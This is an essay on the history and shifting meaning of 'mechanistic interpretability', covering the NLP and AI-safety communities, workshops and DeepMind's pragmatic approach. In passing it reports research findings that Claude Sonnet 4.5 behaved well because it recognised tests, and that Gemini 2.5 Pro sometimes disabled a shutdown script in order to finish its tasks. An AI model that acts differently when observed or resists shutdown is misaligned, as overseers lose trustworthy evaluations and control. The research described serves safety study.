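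The Circuits researchers first studied image models, in a series of articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Some of them then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where they began a new series about language models in December 2021. Studying circuits was a departure for computer vision, where most researchers had relied on saliency maps. But NLP researchers had already spent five years relating what models do to particular layers, neurons and attention heads, so Saphra and Wiegreffe see the newcomers' goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing work.

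The newcomers had a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models better would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the wider AI safety community argued against publishing, because the findings might help others build dangerous systems.

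As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know that a second community existed. The newcomers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's slides for a talk on their paper, self-described mechanistic research first reached an academic conference in 2023.

### Complaints about rediscovery

When the newcomers started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the new papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that an otherwise important paper on controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024, Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community "rediscover manifolds".

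Saphra and Wiegreffe support these complaints by going through the methods one at a time. The table gives some of their examples.

| Method | Earlier work on language | Later work in the mechanistic community |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting vectors | Analogies between word vectors, from 2013 | Directions for truth, sentiment and refusal |
| Probing | Grammar in hidden activations, from 2016 | Linear probes, and sparse autoencoders, which need no labels |
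| Studying neurons | Neurons for sentiment, syntax or bias, from 2017 | Neurons as parts of circuits |
| Studying attention | Heads that follow syntax, from 2019 | Induction heads |
| Activation patching | Two papers from 2020 | Finding the heads behind a behaviour |

The arguments about these methods also recurred. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, and they responded with control tasks and better baselines. Several years later, sparse autoencoder researchers met the same problem when Heap and colleagues applied the method to untrained transformers. The later experiment was still needed because a new method needs its own controls, but anyone who knew the history of probing had good reason to expect the result.

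Some mechanistic interpretability work was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that earlier researchers had described individual attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. They say this excited NLP researchers too. Yoav Artzi, who compared one newer result with an example in a 2014 paper, conceded that current models probably do the same thing much better.

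### Who decides what counts?

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, wrote a popular guide to the field in 2022. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he avoided a strict technical definition. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability research in its culture, research taste and standards of evidence.

The guide counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to a 2022 paper known as ROME. But it classified ROME itself, which uses patching to edit a model, as not mechanistic. The credit was also wrong, because two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe present this as an example of how attempts to separate mechanistic research from other interpretability research had failed.

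More charitably, Nanda may have classified the papers by purpose rather than by author. A technique can be mechanistic when someone uses it to explain a model, even if a paper that uses it to change a model has a different aim. His appeal to culture and taste is stronger evidence for the cultural sense of the term than the classification is, because neither culture nor taste describes a method or a purpose.

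Saphra and Wiegreffe also observe that mechanistic researchers have adopted gradient-based methods, although Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. This only partly reverses his distinction, because edge attribution patching uses gradients, as saliency maps do, but applies them to connections inside the network.

Andreas put the cultural explanation most bluntly in 2024, writing that he still didn't fully understand the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability, but that it seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

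Saphra and Wiegreffe point to money and students to explain why researchers outside that network would want the label. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. Student societies at elite universities discuss it over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, noted that it was the topic that most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD. NLP researchers who need grants and students therefore have a reason to use the name, and many began to do so.

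### What this evidence can show

Saphra and Wiegreffe know this history at first hand, having both published in the older field by 2019, but they also belong to the community that felt overlooked. The complaints they quote are posts, mostly by members of that community. These posts show that several well-informed people saw a social division, but not how many others agreed.

A bigger problem is how the paper sorts research into the two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain in a footnote that they went by the lead authors' networks and how those authors had entered the field, and that some of the work they call mechanistic doesn't use the label. This is a sensible way to write a history of two communities, but it can't show that the label follows the community, because the sorting didn't rely on whether papers used the label.

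The overlap in methods is similarly limited as evidence that the term names a community. It shows that the two groups can't be told apart by their methods. But someone could accept every row of the table and conclude that NLP researchers had been doing mechanistic interpretability since 2016 under another name. The term would then still name a method, but people would have applied it inconsistently.

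A better test would compare papers that use the same method. Suppose someone collected 100 papers that probe language models, 50 from each community. The label would be following the community if 40 of the newcomers' papers and only 5 of the others described their work as mechanistic, but not if about 20 in each group did. Saphra and Wiegreffe report no count like this, so their claim about how often the label describes authors is an informed judgement.

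Even a count wouldn't explain why people choose the label. Grants and eager students give researchers an incentive to use it, but some may have adopted it because it described their existing work. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, and one person can have both.

### From reverse engineering to any use of internals

The technical meaning has continued to widen. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a LessWrong guide for newcomers reading older AI safety texts, illustrates the original meaning with a November 2022 paper on GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects and a January 2023 paper on modular addition. Both papers describe mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. The guide says that the term now covers any technique that looks at a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. People used to call these "transparency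 techniques", and they now call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

This matters when reading old predictions. If someone wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would let us detect a deceptive model, they may have meant that researchers would first work out the model's algorithms. A probe that catches some lies today would be mechanistic in the wider sense, but it wouldn't fulfil a prediction meant that way.

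The post illustrates the change with a few definitions and doesn't try to measure it. The dividing line in its title is also too neat, because Nanda's guide had already given a cultural description of the field in 2022 and avoided a strict definition. Yet the January 2023 paper, on which he was first author, defined the field as reverse engineering.

One reader of the post asked whether people call linear probes mechanistic, and thought it "perverse" if they did. This reader would use "mechanistic interpretability" only for the study of how a network computes something useful, such as work on curve detectors, and "interpretability" for any inspection of weights and activations. They would reserve "ambitious" for explanations that cover every step from input to output. Another reader confirmed that people do use "mechanistic" in the broad sense, and linked to posters from a 2026 workshop as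 evidence.

The exchange shows that "ambitious" is already ambiguous. The work on the 26 heads in GPT-2 is ambitious in the post's sense, because finding them was reverse engineering, but not in the reader's sense, because the explanation leaves gaps.

### What the workshops invite

The mechanistic community's academic workshops show the same widening. In 2024, Barez, Chan and colleagues' *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* described the subject as "reverse-engineering trained neural networks to understand their learned algorithms and internal structure". The next edition, at the NeurIPS conference, asked for papers that improve our ability to understand networks using their internal states, and promised "an expansive view" of what that could mean (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). For the third edition, at ICML in July 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic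 Interpretability* called the field "the study of how neural networks function".

The 2024 wording names a method, and the 2025 wording requires only that researchers use the network's internals. Taken literally, the 2026 phrase doesn't require that, since someone could study how a network functions by varying its inputs. But it comes from a short summary written to interest a broad audience, so it may not be a considered definition. The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invites work on "all aspects of mechanistic interpretability", including applications and theory, which leaves reviewers to decide what counts.

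The organisers' descriptions may also have changed more than their policy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) already welcomed anything that brought people closer to a principled understanding of model internals, even if it wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability. The "expanded scope" in Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) mostly concerned types of contribution, such as replications, critiques and teaching materials. A call for papers shows only what organisers are willing to consider, so a count of accepted papers by method would be better evidence of what reviewers treat as mechanistic.

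Other groups have adopted the name. The MeMo Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) includes mechanistic interpretability in its title alongside neuro-symbolic approaches, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

### "Ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, a task on current models that has a measurable result and stands in for the real goal. The team then recommends trying the simplest methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model.

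The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it judged them by the wrong measure. It had tracked how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more by testing whether a classifier based on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data. It had expected an improvement but by and large didn't find one. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering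 things that nobody thought to look for.

Under the heading "Is This Really Mech Interp?", the team answers, "We would say no, it is not. We are proposing something broader." It adds that "semantics are unimportant here" and that it doesn't particularly care what its own name is. It cares that interpretability researchers have built up "valuable skills, tools, and tastes" that they can apply to other problems. In 2022, Nanda had used research taste to say which work was mechanistic, whereas the team treats taste as something researchers keep when they move from mechanistic work to other problems.

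The team does offer a definition of mechanistic interpretability, with the warning that the field has no consensus on one. "Mechanistic" means that the work is about a model's internals, "interpretability" means that it is about understanding or explaining behaviour, and mechanistic interpretability is whatever meets both conditions. Here is how the definition applies to some examples:

| Work | About internals? | About understanding? | Mechanistic? |
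|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads in GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A probe that shows where a model represents French | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing a weight only to alter a fact | Yes | No | No |
| Testing an explanation of behaviour by changing the prompt | No | Yes | No |

The last row describes one of the team's own projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they saw no need to look at its activations.

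This project meets neither of the technical definitions that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, but it came from one of the best-known mechanistic interpretability teams, so it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense. Yet the team says that its broader approach isn't mechanistic interpretability. The researchers would have had no reason to say this if the label only described who did the work.

The ICML 2026 workshop, by contrast, suggests that the name refers to a group of people with a shared history who disagree about what to do next. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed its programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so a workshop on mechanistic interpretability gave a central place to an approach that its best-known supporters say is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

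The disagreement is mostly about how to make progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that don't require it. Under this pressure, only research that improves the measured result survives, even if it explains nothing. One reader of the DeepMind post objected more generally that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have justified them in advance by their practical benefits.

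The DeepMind team concedes that some of the field should continue with curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much to do. They also can't rule out that the ambitious goals will succeed with more time and investment. Nanda has sounded more pessimistic in public. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

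### Definitions that still name a method

Written definitions of mechanistic interpretability nearly always describe a type of research rather than a community. Even the loosest recent ones mention networks and how they work, and none mentions a forum or a social circle. The reader who objected to calling probes "mechanistic" was also relying on a technical meaning. If the word were only a group's name, it would not be perverse to apply it to that group's probes.

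Circuit analysis also remains a recognisable practice. Researchers trace a behaviour through heads, latents or weights and then test the result by intervening, and a newcomer can learn this method from their papers without knowing the researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers still build heavily on circuits and that this work has also inspired NLP researchers. They list some differences of interest, such as more linguistics and automata theory in NLP and more work on how models change during training in the mechanistic community, but they find researchers from both communities working on each topic.

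The most recent account is in the survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra. They describe mechanistic interpretability as one approach within interpretability that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They say the term became established as interest in these mechanisms grew, and that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term".

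This doesn't contradict Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), whose broad cultural sense already described researchers from both communities using one name. The two accounts differ mainly about the cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasise funding, students and the energy of the newer community, while the survey emphasises a common interest in mechanisms. Both could be true, and the survey briefly summarises the history without testing either explanation.

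The survey also allows much earlier research to count as part of the field's history, including Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of a small recurrent network. Elman used a statistical method to simplify the network's activations and follow how they changed from word to word. His study is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, so the survey combines a definition based on mechanisms with a more inclusive history. It also groups six orientations in current research under the same name, including pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability, although their goals and assumptions differ.

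The older community still uses its own name. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced the ninth edition of its workshop, and its *Call for Papers* (2026) describes the subject as interpreting and explaining NLP models, drawing on psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as machine learning. The broad cultural sense of "mechanistic", which covers everyone who interprets language models, is therefore common but not universal.

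### What a shared name costs and what it brings

Critics mainly worry that researchers waste time on problems others have already solved. Saphra and Wiegreffe give examples but do not estimate how much time researchers have wasted. Some repetition is useful, because a result from a small recurrent network may not hold in a large transformer.

Researchers who miss the earlier literature can miss stricter tests as well as waste time. A student who learned about activation patching from Nanda's guide would have traced it to ROME and might never have found the 2020 papers. One of those papers came from Geiger's group, which went on to develop interchange interventions, a much stricter test than seeing whether patching changes an answer. Many popular guides make the earlier work easier to miss by starting their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

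The newer community has, however, brought a lot of money, interest and people to a field that once struggled to find an audience. Wiblin describes growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, and the 2025 workshop at NeurIPS drew over 600 people. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. A common name also makes it easier for researchers to find each other. ICML (2024) lists Saphra and Geiger on the panel of the first academic workshop, beside researchers from Google DeepMind and the research group EleutherAI.

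Some of these benefits depend on the AI safety community's continued interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that if that community turned away from mechanistic interpretability, many researchers might leave and some funding might disappear. The DeepMind team has made a milder turn of this kind, moving away from reverse engineering but still studying models' internals when that helps.

A shared name also doesn't make people read each other's papers. In their 2024 slides, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. The year before, Belinkov had argued that shared conferences would help the field grow even if researchers disagreed about methods. Shared conferences would also address the complaints about rediscovery more directly than a shared name would, since a reviewer who knows the earlier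 work can point it out before a paper appears.
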